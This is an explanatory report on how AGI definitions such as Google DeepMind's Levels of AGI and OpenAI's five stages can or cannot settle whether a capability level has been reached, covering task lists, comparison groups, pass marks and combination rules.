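# Operational definitions of AGI and whether they can settle that a level has been reached

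## What a definition must fix before it can settle a dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain" in speed and complexity, reason with general knowledge, and work in industrial or military operations wherever a human mind would otherwise be needed. He added that they did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, so long as they could replace people in work such as running a factory or planning a battle.

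The term spread by another route. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", decided that the title was too controversial, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". He and Goertzel wanted a contrast with narrow AI, programs that do one thing. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so" and recalls hearing of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Legg's Google DeepMind colleagues Burnell, Yamamori and others, dates the coinage to 2001. It quotes a definition from the book that requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve new problems. The definition doesn't mention the human level, which Goertzel still regards as "an arbitrary point", as he told Musser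 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

Definitions have since come to focus on human-level performance. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) describe the common core as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". Nearly everyone accepts some version of this phrase, but it has done very little to settle whether AGI has arrived. The policy researcher Helen Toner counted serious claims in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that it had, alongside equally serious forecasts that it was a decade or more away. OpenAI added another claim in September 2026 when it released GPT-6 Astra.

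The question matters for misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, because people often tie warnings and safeguards to a system reaching some level. If nobody can establish that a system has reached that level, the safeguards are delayed while people argue about it. If the level has little to do with the abilities a given threat requires, the safeguards come at the wrong time.

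### Operational definitions

An operational definition states which observations would show that a term applies. Two friends can disagree about whether a woman is fit without either of them getting a fact wrong, because one is thinking of her resting heart rate and the other of whether she could carry a sofa upstairs. If they disagree about whether she ran a marathon in under three hours, they can settle it by looking up the results.

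The argument ends because race organisers set the distance, banned bicycles and appointed officials to keep the time before the race. It can start again over anything they left open. Many races record one time from the starting gun and another from the moment the runner crosses the start line. If a runner finished in 3:00:20 by the gun and 2:59:50 by her chip, the friends can't settle whether she ran "under three hours" until they choose which time to use.

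A definition of AGI must specify six things before it can settle a dispute: which tasks count; which people form the comparison group; what the pass mark is; what combination rule turns many results into one verdict; exactly what is being tested, and in what test setup; and who judges, on what evidence and by when.

### The six choices

Morris and colleagues point out that Legg's definition, a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, does not specify which tasks or which people. Most recent definitions leave out physical work, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his five tests, which would require a robot. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) excludes motor skills and specialised job knowledge, while OpenAI's 2018 charter includes much of that knowledge by counting "economically valuable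 work". Unless a definition fixes the task list, people can keep disputing whether a system qualifies by adding or removing tasks that it fails.

The choice of comparison group affects the result as much as the choice of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's programming is compared with that of programmers. A system that writes mediocre code does better than most adults, who cannot program, but worse than most programmers. If a definition names no group, one side can cite this result as above the human level and the other can cite it as below.

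A pass mark must specify both a score and how reliably a system has to reach it. The score might be the median of the comparison group or its 99th percentile. Reliability is easier to forget, but it matters a lot for AI systems. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, particularly a long one with many steps. A system that succeeds nine times in ten passes easily if one success is enough, but it has only about a one-in-three chance of getting through ten independent attempts without a failure. If the definition leaves the pass mark open, people will circulate a recording of one success and a recording of one failure as proof of opposite conclusions.

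A definition must also state a combination rule, which turns results on separate tasks into one verdict. "Most tasks" is a loose rule; others are a plain average, a weighted average, or a requirement to pass every item. Without a stated rule, an optimist can quote the average and a sceptic the worst result without either misreporting anything.

A definition must also specify whether the test applies to a model alone or to a model with tools. A language model on its own is a mediocre chess player, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that one with internet access and permission to run code could download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, partly because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and the parts may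 not be separable. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of memory for historical events also no longer measures memory once the system can search the web. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools. Unless the definition specifies the setup, the result can still be disputed, because sceptics can credit any success to the tools and supporters can blame any failure on their absence.

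A definition must also settle who decides whether a level has been reached. Burnell and colleagues want private test items, so that a system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Hendrycks and colleagues say they specify their tasks in enough detail for anyone to check by hand. The choice of judge matters because few of the candidates are disinterested. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI because they have promised it so loudly. The opposite bias is older. Musser recalls that researchers used to redraw the line between human and machine after each advance, in chess, in Go and then in conversation, to keep the two apart. If a definition has no judge, no agreed evidence and no date, either side can keep putting off conceding.

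### Decidable and valid

A definition is decidable when people who disagree must reach the same verdict once they agree on the evidence. Making all six choices precisely is enough to make a definition decidable, but not to make it valid, which requires that the test measure what it is meant to measure. The three-hour marathon is decidable, but it is a poor measure of fitness because a champion swimmer with bad knees would fail it.

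The Turing test shows that a test can give a definite answer without settling the dispute. A judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. If the number of judges and the length of the conversation are fixed, the test yields a clear result. Morris and colleagues object that in practice it tends to show how easily people are fooled. Modern language models already pass some versions of it, but hardly anyone thinks this settles whether AGI has been reached.

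Other definitions have the opposite fault, naming something worth knowing but giving no verdict on it. Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by what they refer to, and find a different fault in each kind. Definitions by internals, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect, are hard to apply because internals are hard to observe. Definitions by behaviour in controlled tests do give verdicts, but they encourage developers to build systems that beat the tests without being useful elsewhere. Definitions by impact, such as OpenAI's, are the most attractive to anyone interested in consequences, since an AI that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would clearly matter. But Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a fact about the world more than about the system. Whether an AI can outdo a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments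 on patients, and it might take decades to find out fully. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where a nuclear explosion made it unmistakable that the goal had been reached.

To avoid the delay, Morris and colleagues had already proposed that a definition should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since law, ethics and social acceptance can all hold back a capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this helps, because they think no laboratory imitation of a job reproduces enough of its complications to show that a system could do it. The two sides disagree about how well performance on a realistic sample of work predicts performance in the job itself, which is an empirical question. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt may prove too strong for work done entirely on a computer, where a test can closely resemble the job, but it looks sounder for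 work that depends on colleagues, clients and permission. Cognitive tests are even further removed from real jobs, so definitions based on them face the same problem. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how a weakness in one of the ten mental faculties they identify affects real-world performance.

### Jagged profiles and the combination rule

The combination rule seldom makes a large difference for people, because someone who does well on one broad ability usually does well on the others. A single figure such as an IQ score therefore carries some information about all of them. AI systems, however, have jagged profiles, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it in the same system.

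*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. On a mathematics competition, the model scored 13.2, while the human experts' average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its score was 1.99 standard deviations above that average, in roughly the top 3%. On a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41%, while people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. That result was 1.02 standard deviations below average, in about the bottom 16%. Averaging the two results places the model about half a standard deviation above the human level, but judging it by the weaker result places it clearly below. The paper notes that people's abilities are uneven too, and counts a model as jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern. Unevenness can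 also change between models, as with the successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored above the human average on both tests.

If a system scores 60% on every ability, its average, median and lowest scores are all 60%, so it makes no difference which of them a definition uses. These three figures move further apart as the system's scores become more uneven.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, measured how far. He started from the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, on ten abilities that each count for 10% of the total. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nothing at all for storing new long-term memories. Fourati then ran the same ten numbers through a family of averages called generalised means:

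M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score.

| Combination rule | GPT-5's score |
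|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% |

The 16% also depends on an adjustment Fourati makes to the formula. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so he replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. A replacement a thousand times larger would double the score. He also simulates a successor identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score rises from 0 to 30%. The ordinary average rises by 3 points, while the geometric mean, calculated with the same formula, rises from 16% to about 55%. Two people could therefore honestly disagree about whether the improvement was small or transformative because they used different averages.

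Fourati favours the stricter rules because abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system limits the whole. This argument has some merit for a system that has to work alone for weeks, where an inability to retain anything new would impair many of its other abilities. It is weaker for a system that works beside people or tools able to supply what it lacks. He grants that the strictest rules give almost no credit for real progress, and his own proposal, which averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. The ten scores don't determine which of these figures is right, because that depends on what the person asking wants to know.

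### The Bay Area comparison

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the vagueness of AGI to that of the San Francisco Bay Area's border. From far away, everyone agrees where the Bay Area is, and the vague border matters only to someone getting close.

The comparison explains why a loose term worked for so long. When the AI of the day filtered spam and read postcodes, everybody understood roughly what "AGI" meant, and arguing about its exact boundary would have been pedantic. The comparison also explains why disputes have multiplied as systems have improved, even if everyone is arguing in good faith. Toner makes much the same point by comparing AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" that looks like a single spot from a distance and that today's systems have now entered.

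But a driver heading for the Bay Area crosses every plausible version of its border within an hour or two. In the same way, Toner notes, a system would meet every definition of AGI at about the same time if AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person. Because AI's abilities are jagged, a system can easily meet one definition while falling far short of another, and this can last for years.

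A geographic border is also easy to settle with a list of counties, because little depends on which side of the line a town falls. People expect a great deal to follow from AGI, so a definition chosen for convenience may miss whatever they were worried about. Toner would drop the term and have people name the particular change they expect to matter, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans for its energy and chips. That would help with validity, but most of the work of making the definition decidable would remain, since "fully automated" research also needs a list of tasks, a standard of quality and a limit on the human help allowed.

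## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Toner's answer to the vagueness of "AGI" is to stop using the term, while Google DeepMind kept it and divided AGI into levels, much as engineers grade self-driving from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5. Morris and colleagues released the framework in 2023, published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. Many later authors build on it or argue with it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use one of its levels to set the scope of Google DeepMind's safety plan. Burnell and colleagues, who in 2026 proposed a way of measuring progress, describe the framework as a first step.

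### The six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does each). It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. A system capable of the required tasks should qualify even if it hasn't been deployed to do them. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if those are harder to score than a standard exam. The definition should set out stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

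Under the principle of "capabilities, not processes", a system doesn't have to think as people do, be conscious or have feelings to count as AGI. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Morris and colleagues reject this as a criterion because scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine. They also reject likeness to the brain, which was part of Gubrud's 1997 definition, because language models succeed without learning the way people do. They allow that research into the internals of models may one day make it practical to measure processes.

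This helps make a definition decidable, because someone who believes that a system only imitates understanding has to name a task that it fails as a result. The drawback is that how a system reaches its answers can be evidence of what else it can do. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that exams such as the bar exam cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do other things that lawyers do, but this may not be true of a machine. Testers can meet her objection without looking inside the system by setting tasks that it cannot have seen. The verdict then depends heavily on who writes those tasks and how much they differ from the old ones.

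Morris and colleagues' principle of "potential, not deployment" keeps legal and social obstacles from delaying a system's classification. It is also safer, because requiring deployment would mean releasing a system in order to classify it.

One of the paper's examples shows that "potential" is ambiguous. The 2023 version of "Levels of AGI" rated DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that turns written descriptions into pictures, at the Expert level, but added that it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write the prompts that got the best out of it. The paper concluded that benchmarks should measure "deployed rather than idealized performance". The principle of judging potential allows a system to count as AGI before anyone releases it, but doesn't settle whether a specialist or an ordinary user should operate the system during the test, and for DALL-E 2 that choice changes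 the level.

### The grid

The framework places each system in a grid by performance and generality. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
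| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays Go | Not yet achieved |
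| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they classed them as Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", a term Shah and colleagues had already introduced. It kept the 2023 ratings, so "not yet achieved" isn't an assessment of 2026 systems.

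The grid can clear up disagreements between people who mean different things by "AGI". In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading chatbots already were AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues place that claim at Emerging AGI. They match Legg's definition to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, to Exceptional AGI. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI could accept everything Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reported about the chatbots and still deny that AGI had arrived. The grid is less helpful when two people both mean Competent AGI but disagree about whether a particular system has reached it.

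Some critics also want finer levels of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five, the highest for a system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks in every domain. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to them the criticism that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. A system that was excellent at law, medicine and programming but useless at everything else would fit awkwardly in either column, and a graded scale would describe it better. But a graded scale also has more boundaries, and each needs a list of tasks and a numerical threshold.

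### What the framework leaves open

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their account of generality leaves three questions open: which tasks make up the set, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some tasks are compulsory. On the last question, they describe metacognitive abilities as "key prerequisites" for generality in their principles, but ask in their discussion of testing whether a system must always have them. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison group may use tools, including AI tools, and suspect that the answer will vary by task.

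"Levels of AGI" describes what an AGI benchmark should contain but does not provide one. The benchmark would be a broad suite of tasks covering language, mathematics, logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning new skills. Some tasks would be open-ended enough to need human graders. Because nobody can list everything a general system might do, the paper calls for a "living benchmark" with a procedure for writing and agreeing on new tasks.

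The required share of tasks has the largest effect on whether a system is judged to have reached a level, but its wording varies. In the text explaining the grid, a level requires a given performance on "most" tasks. In the discussion of testing, a system qualifies if it passes "the majority" of the benchmark. In a footnote, the expected figure is "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, since people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent. Shah and colleagues, restating Level 4 for their safety plan, require only "a wide range" of tasks.

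Suppose everyone accepts a benchmark of 100 tasks. A system reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 30 tasks, at least the 90th on 70, at least the 50th on 92, and at least the level of an unskilled person on 97. It fails the other three completely.

| Share of tasks required | Highest level reached |
|---|---|
| More than half | Expert |
| 90% | Competent |
| 95% | Emerging |
| 100% | None |

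People who agree on every result in this example can still disagree about the system's level. An optimist who takes "most" to mean a majority can call it Expert AGI, while a sceptic who takes the footnote to mean 95% can place it at the level of the 2023 chatbots. Under a rule of 100%, it doesn't reach even the first level, although it matches or beats the typical specialist at 92 tasks.

A compulsory task could override all of this. If learning a new skill is compulsory, and is one of the five tasks on which the system does at least as well as an unskilled person but worse than the median skilled one, the system is Emerging at best, even under the majority rule.

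Adding tasks can also change the level without any change in the system. If the testers add three tasks and the system fails them all, it reaches the 50th percentile on 92 tasks out of 103, or 89.3%. Under the 90% rule, it drops from Competent to Emerging. Under the 95% rule, it loses even the Emerging level, because 97 out of 103 is 94.2%. The developers could fairly complain that the requirements had changed, though it would also be fair for the testers to answer that they had always planned to add tasks.

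*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a method for judging whether definitions of AGI are fit to settle public claims. One criterion is that revisions leave verdicts on known results unchanged and that people can still interpret results from earlier versions. A living benchmark could meet this criterion by publishing numbered editions, so that a system rated "Competent on the 2026 edition" would keep that rating permanently. Each claim would then be precise, but people would still have to agree on which edition mattered.

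Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the mix of levels a system reaches on different tasks in its model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits. In the example, the developer would publish the 30, 70, 92 and 97. The optimist and the sceptic could agree on those numbers, and anyone could apply the rule they prefer to them.

### Denying a level and confirming one

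Morris and colleagues set different tests for ruling out a level and for confirming it. To rule it out, someone must find "several" tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. They say people can treat the system as having reached the level for practical purposes once it passes the majority of the benchmark, including new tasks that the testers add. It might still fail some test that nobody has tried, but they expect such failures to be too specialised or odd to matter.

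The two tests can conflict. The system in the example falls short of the median skilled adult on eight tasks. If people can typically do those tasks, a critic has several grounds for denying that the system is Competent, even though it qualifies as Expert under the majority rule. Reading "majority" as the footnote's "very high percentage" reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because neither that phrase nor "several" specifies a number.

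Even with both numbers settled, denying a level would be easier than confirming it. A few failures that anyone can check are enough to deny it, but confirming it requires a judgment about tasks nobody has tried. Suppose the system cannot read a clock with hands. One person calls this a quirk, because the system can always get the time in digits. Another points out that most ten-year-olds can do it, and asks what else the system can't do. They disagree about whether the failure is odd enough to ignore, and the framework has no rule for deciding that.

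Some asymmetry of this kind is unavoidable, since a claim about a whole range of tasks goes beyond any finite list of results. The asymmetry makes people who apply the framework cautious about declaring success. That caution is reasonable when a company is advertising a product, but less suitable for a warning. Aguilera Briones observes that a definition meant to trigger protective action early should tolerate false alarms, but one meant to settle public claims should not.

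Legg, who co-wrote the framework, has since described a way to end the search for failures. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a system would first have to pass a suite of all the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system would then look for weak points. If they found none after months of searching, the system would have reached what Legg calls minimal AGI.

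This is an improvement, because critics would have a fair chance to find a failure and would have to concede if they ran out of time. The revised rule still needs an exact number of months, a choice of searchers and a definition of a weak point. It is also much stricter than the original, because a single confirmed weakness could delay the verdict. Systems with uneven abilities tend to have weaknesses somewhere, so the rule might withhold the label from a system that already did most things better than most people.

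### Who counts as a skilled adult

Above the Emerging level, systems are compared with skilled adults, which avoids crediting a system with competence at a task merely because most people have never learned it. But the same percentile then requires very different levels of ability for different tasks. Most adults in an English-speaking country can write English, so a Competent AGI would need only ordinary ability to do better than half of them. Hittite, a language of ancient Anatolia, is read only by a few specialists who have studied it for years. If it were on the list of tasks, a Competent AGI would also have to match a professional scholar of Hittite.

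The upper levels can also merge when the comparison group is small. If exactly forty people can do a task, a system that beats thirty-nine of them has outperformed 97.5% of the group, which is short of Exceptional, and a system that beats all forty is Superhuman. No result falls between the two, so any system that reaches Exceptional on that task also reaches Superhuman.

Specialist tasks make the Emerging level easy to reach, because there a system is compared with an unskilled person. Such a person would score zero on translating Hittite, and a program could match that by returning a blank page. The same tasks make the Competent level hard to reach, so adding more of them to the benchmark widens the gap between the two levels.

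Someone must also decide how much skill a person needs to count as skilled. A system might write better code than 60% of people who have finished an introductory programming course but only 20% of professional programmers. It is Competent at programming if the comparison group includes everyone who finished the course, but not if it includes only professionals.

Researchers at Google DeepMind haven't always used the same comparison group. Morris and colleagues justified their Expert rating for DALL-E 2 by saying that its pictures were better than most people could draw, although their own rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) equates Competent AGI with "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks", without specifying that the humans be skilled at those tasks. Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both the framework and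 this report. The looser wording does little harm in the report, which is about what might come after AGI and explicitly sets finer distinctions aside. It would matter a great deal in a dispute over whether AGI had arrived, because the median adult cannot program at all.

Legg has used a third definition. In a post quoted in Marcus's *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Legg defines AGI as better than typical human performance on "virtually all" the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This definition has an easier comparison group than the grid and covers fewer tasks, since it leaves out specialist skills such as reading Hittite, but it requires success on a larger share of them. Marcus calls it "a subtle redefinition that dramatically moves the goal posts" from how he and Legg had publicly discussed the term the year before. A system could meet Legg's definition but fall short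 of Competent AGI because it fails at specialist work. It could also reach Competent AGI but not meet Legg's definition, if its few failures were all on everyday tasks.

The comparison group is even harder to define when people use tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some. By the same reasoning, an AI system that does office work would be compared with professionals who use AI. As their tools improved, the 50th percentile would rise, and a system could lose its level without getting worse.

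Genewein and colleagues describe this as a moving target. They point out that, in the extreme case, people allowed to use any tool could match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. To avoid this, they tie AGI to the abilities of today's individuals. Their comparison for superintelligence is stricter, with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years using only the technology and learning of 2010. A fixed date would make the grid more decidable too, but over time the result would become less informative about whether a system could replace the people then doing a job.

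### The framework and the six choices

Each of the six choices that a decidable definition must make is partly or wholly open in this framework.

| Choice | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cognitive and metacognitive, not physical | The list, and any compulsory tasks |
| Comparison group | Adults with the relevant skill | How much skill they need |
| Pass mark | The 50th, 90th or 99th percentile, or above everyone | Reliability over repeated tries |
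| Combination rule | The level must hold on "most" tasks | The exact share |
| Test setup | No need for deployment | The tools, and who operates the system |
| Judge | Nothing | Who decides, on what evidence and by when |

The pass mark is incomplete, although it looks the most exact of the six. Morris and colleagues object to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim partly because they think a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, doesn't yet perform well enough. But they don't specify how many attempts the percentiles in their own grid cover. If the best of a system's ten essays beats 90% of skilled writers and its average essay beats 45%, the system is Expert by its best attempt and below Competent by its average.

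Morris and colleagues say they left so much open because writing a benchmark is immensely complex and should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. Their own aim was to clarify what such a benchmark should measure. They don't mention another good reason for this restraint, which is that Google DeepMind builds systems that the grid would classify, so rivals would have had little cause to trust a pass mark it had set alone. Aguilera Briones argues that an interest of this kind weakens a definition's claim to serve as a public standard, though it doesn't make the definition false.

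The defence works better for some of the gaps than for others. Morris told Scientific American that determining the right tasks for comparing machines with people is "an active area of research", and research can show which tasks predict performance at work. The paper also describes the required share of tasks as an open research question, but research can only partly answer it. Research could establish how often a system that passes 90% of the tasks goes wrong in ordinary use, but somebody would still have to decide whether that was too often to call the system "general", and the framework gives nobody the authority to decide.

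## OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale became known through a news story, whereas Google DeepMind published its framework as a paper with reasons for each choice. OpenAI showed the scale to employees at a staff meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*, which carries Bloomberg's text, executives and other senior leaders had created the scale and considered it a work in progress. They planned to share it with investors and other outsiders, and might change it based on feedback from employees, investors and the board.

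Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. Bloomberg's article describes most of the stages more fully.

| Stage | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | AI that can converse with people |
| 2: Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
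| 3: Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same |

OpenAI calls these levels, but this report uses "stages" to avoid confusion with Google DeepMind's levels. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a test or a pass mark for any stage, so anyone judging whether a system has reached one has only these descriptions and executives' statements to go by.

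### Which stages OpenAI has claimed

At the July meeting, executives told employees that the company was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. They also demonstrated a GPT-4 research project that OpenAI thought showed some new skills approaching human reasoning.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that on 18 September the chief executive, Sam Altman, said o1 was taking the company from stage 1 to the beginning of stage 2. He added that stage 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". About two weeks later, at OpenAI's developer conference, he said of o1 that "we clearly got to level two", according to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). He may have meant the same thing both times, but the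 scale doesn't specify whether a system at the beginning of a stage has reached it.

Altman expected Agents "in the not distant future" and was a little less certain about the next step. His remarks about o1 are still the clearest claim that OpenAI has reached a particular stage. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions no stage. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out goals in a 2026 note that, as reported in TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, also don't mention the scale. They were an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a personal AGI for everyone.

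### How the reading changes the stage

The date AI reached even stage 1, Chatbots, depends on what counts as conversational language. ELIZA, a program from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. If ELIZA's replies count, AI reached stage 1 more than fifty years before ChatGPT.

How hard the Reasoners stage is to reach depends on the problems and on who attempts them. A chemist with a doctorate is no better than a historian at working out which of two train tickets is cheaper, but far better at predicting the result of a chemical reaction. A system could match people with doctorates on everyday puzzles and fall well short of them in their own subjects. Taking away the person's tools makes the stage easier to reach, especially if the system keeps its own. When Altman said that o1 had reached the stage, he called it "a very smart model" but didn't cite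 a comparison with people who have doctorates.

The document's wording for Agents, "systems that can take actions", is so broad that OpenAI arguably met it at the conference where Altman described the stage as still to come. An AI assistant there telephoned an employee who was playing a shopkeeper and ordered 400 chocolate-covered strawberries. Bloomberg's version excludes a short phone call by requiring several days of action, but a simple program that checks air fares every hour for a week and buys a ticket when the price drops would still qualify. Altman's version at the conference, "the equivalent of multiple days of human effort", is more demanding. It measures how long the task would take a person, and he expected agents to finish a month of such work in an hour. An agent that did so would meet Altman's version but might never run for the several days that Bloomberg's requires.

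Whether a system has reached the Organizations stage depends almost entirely on which organisation people have in mind, be it a two-person bookkeeping firm or a car manufacturer. Altman told the conference that a system better at AI research than all of OpenAI would feel like an important break with the past. That is a far higher standard than being able to do a bookkeeping firm's work.

### What counts as an Innovator

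The Innovators stage is the hardest to define because accounts word it differently. OpenAI's document describes AI that can "aid in invention", while The Decoder describes AI that "can make new inventions". Axios wrote in September 2024 that such a system can help discover new information. Altman told the developer conference that this step could "really increase the rate of new scientific discovery". A system could fit one of these descriptions and not another, for example by helping with an invention but being unable to invent anything alone, or by inventing something alone but having little effect on science as a whole.

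Two mathematical results from 2026 show how much the choice matters. In May, an OpenAI model solved the 80-year-old unit distance problem, which OpenAI's *Milestone* page lists among the company's results. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that the flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

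OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

If "aid in invention" means helping, both results qualify easily, but so does much older software, such as the simulations engineers have used for decades to design aircraft. On this reading, AI arguably reached stage 4 before it could converse well.

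If the phrase means inventing without help, the answer depends on what people contributed. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the new solution to work from. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others.

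This is a lot of help, but doctoral students get similar help. A supervisor often suggests the problem, finds the money and passes on what other students have tried, and the student still gets credit for the proof. By that standard, the agents invented the proof themselves, since OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' own results. A stricter standard could require a system to choose its own problem and decide where to focus, and here people did both. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as "autonomous" and as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, so its description could support either reading.

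OpenAI may also have had outside help. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI later learned that the rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

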